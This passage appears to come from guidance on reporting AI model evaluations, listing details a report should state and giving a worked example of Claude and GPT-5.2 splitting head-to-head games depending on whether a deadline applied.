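| Exact model versions, prompts, languages, settings and any scaffold | The same model can behave differently under other conditions |
| The standard for a good decision, or a statement that there is none | Readers may otherwise mistake a tendency for a grade |

Claude and GPT-5.2 each won three of their games against each other. Claude won all three games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. The two sets of games used different scenarios, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.
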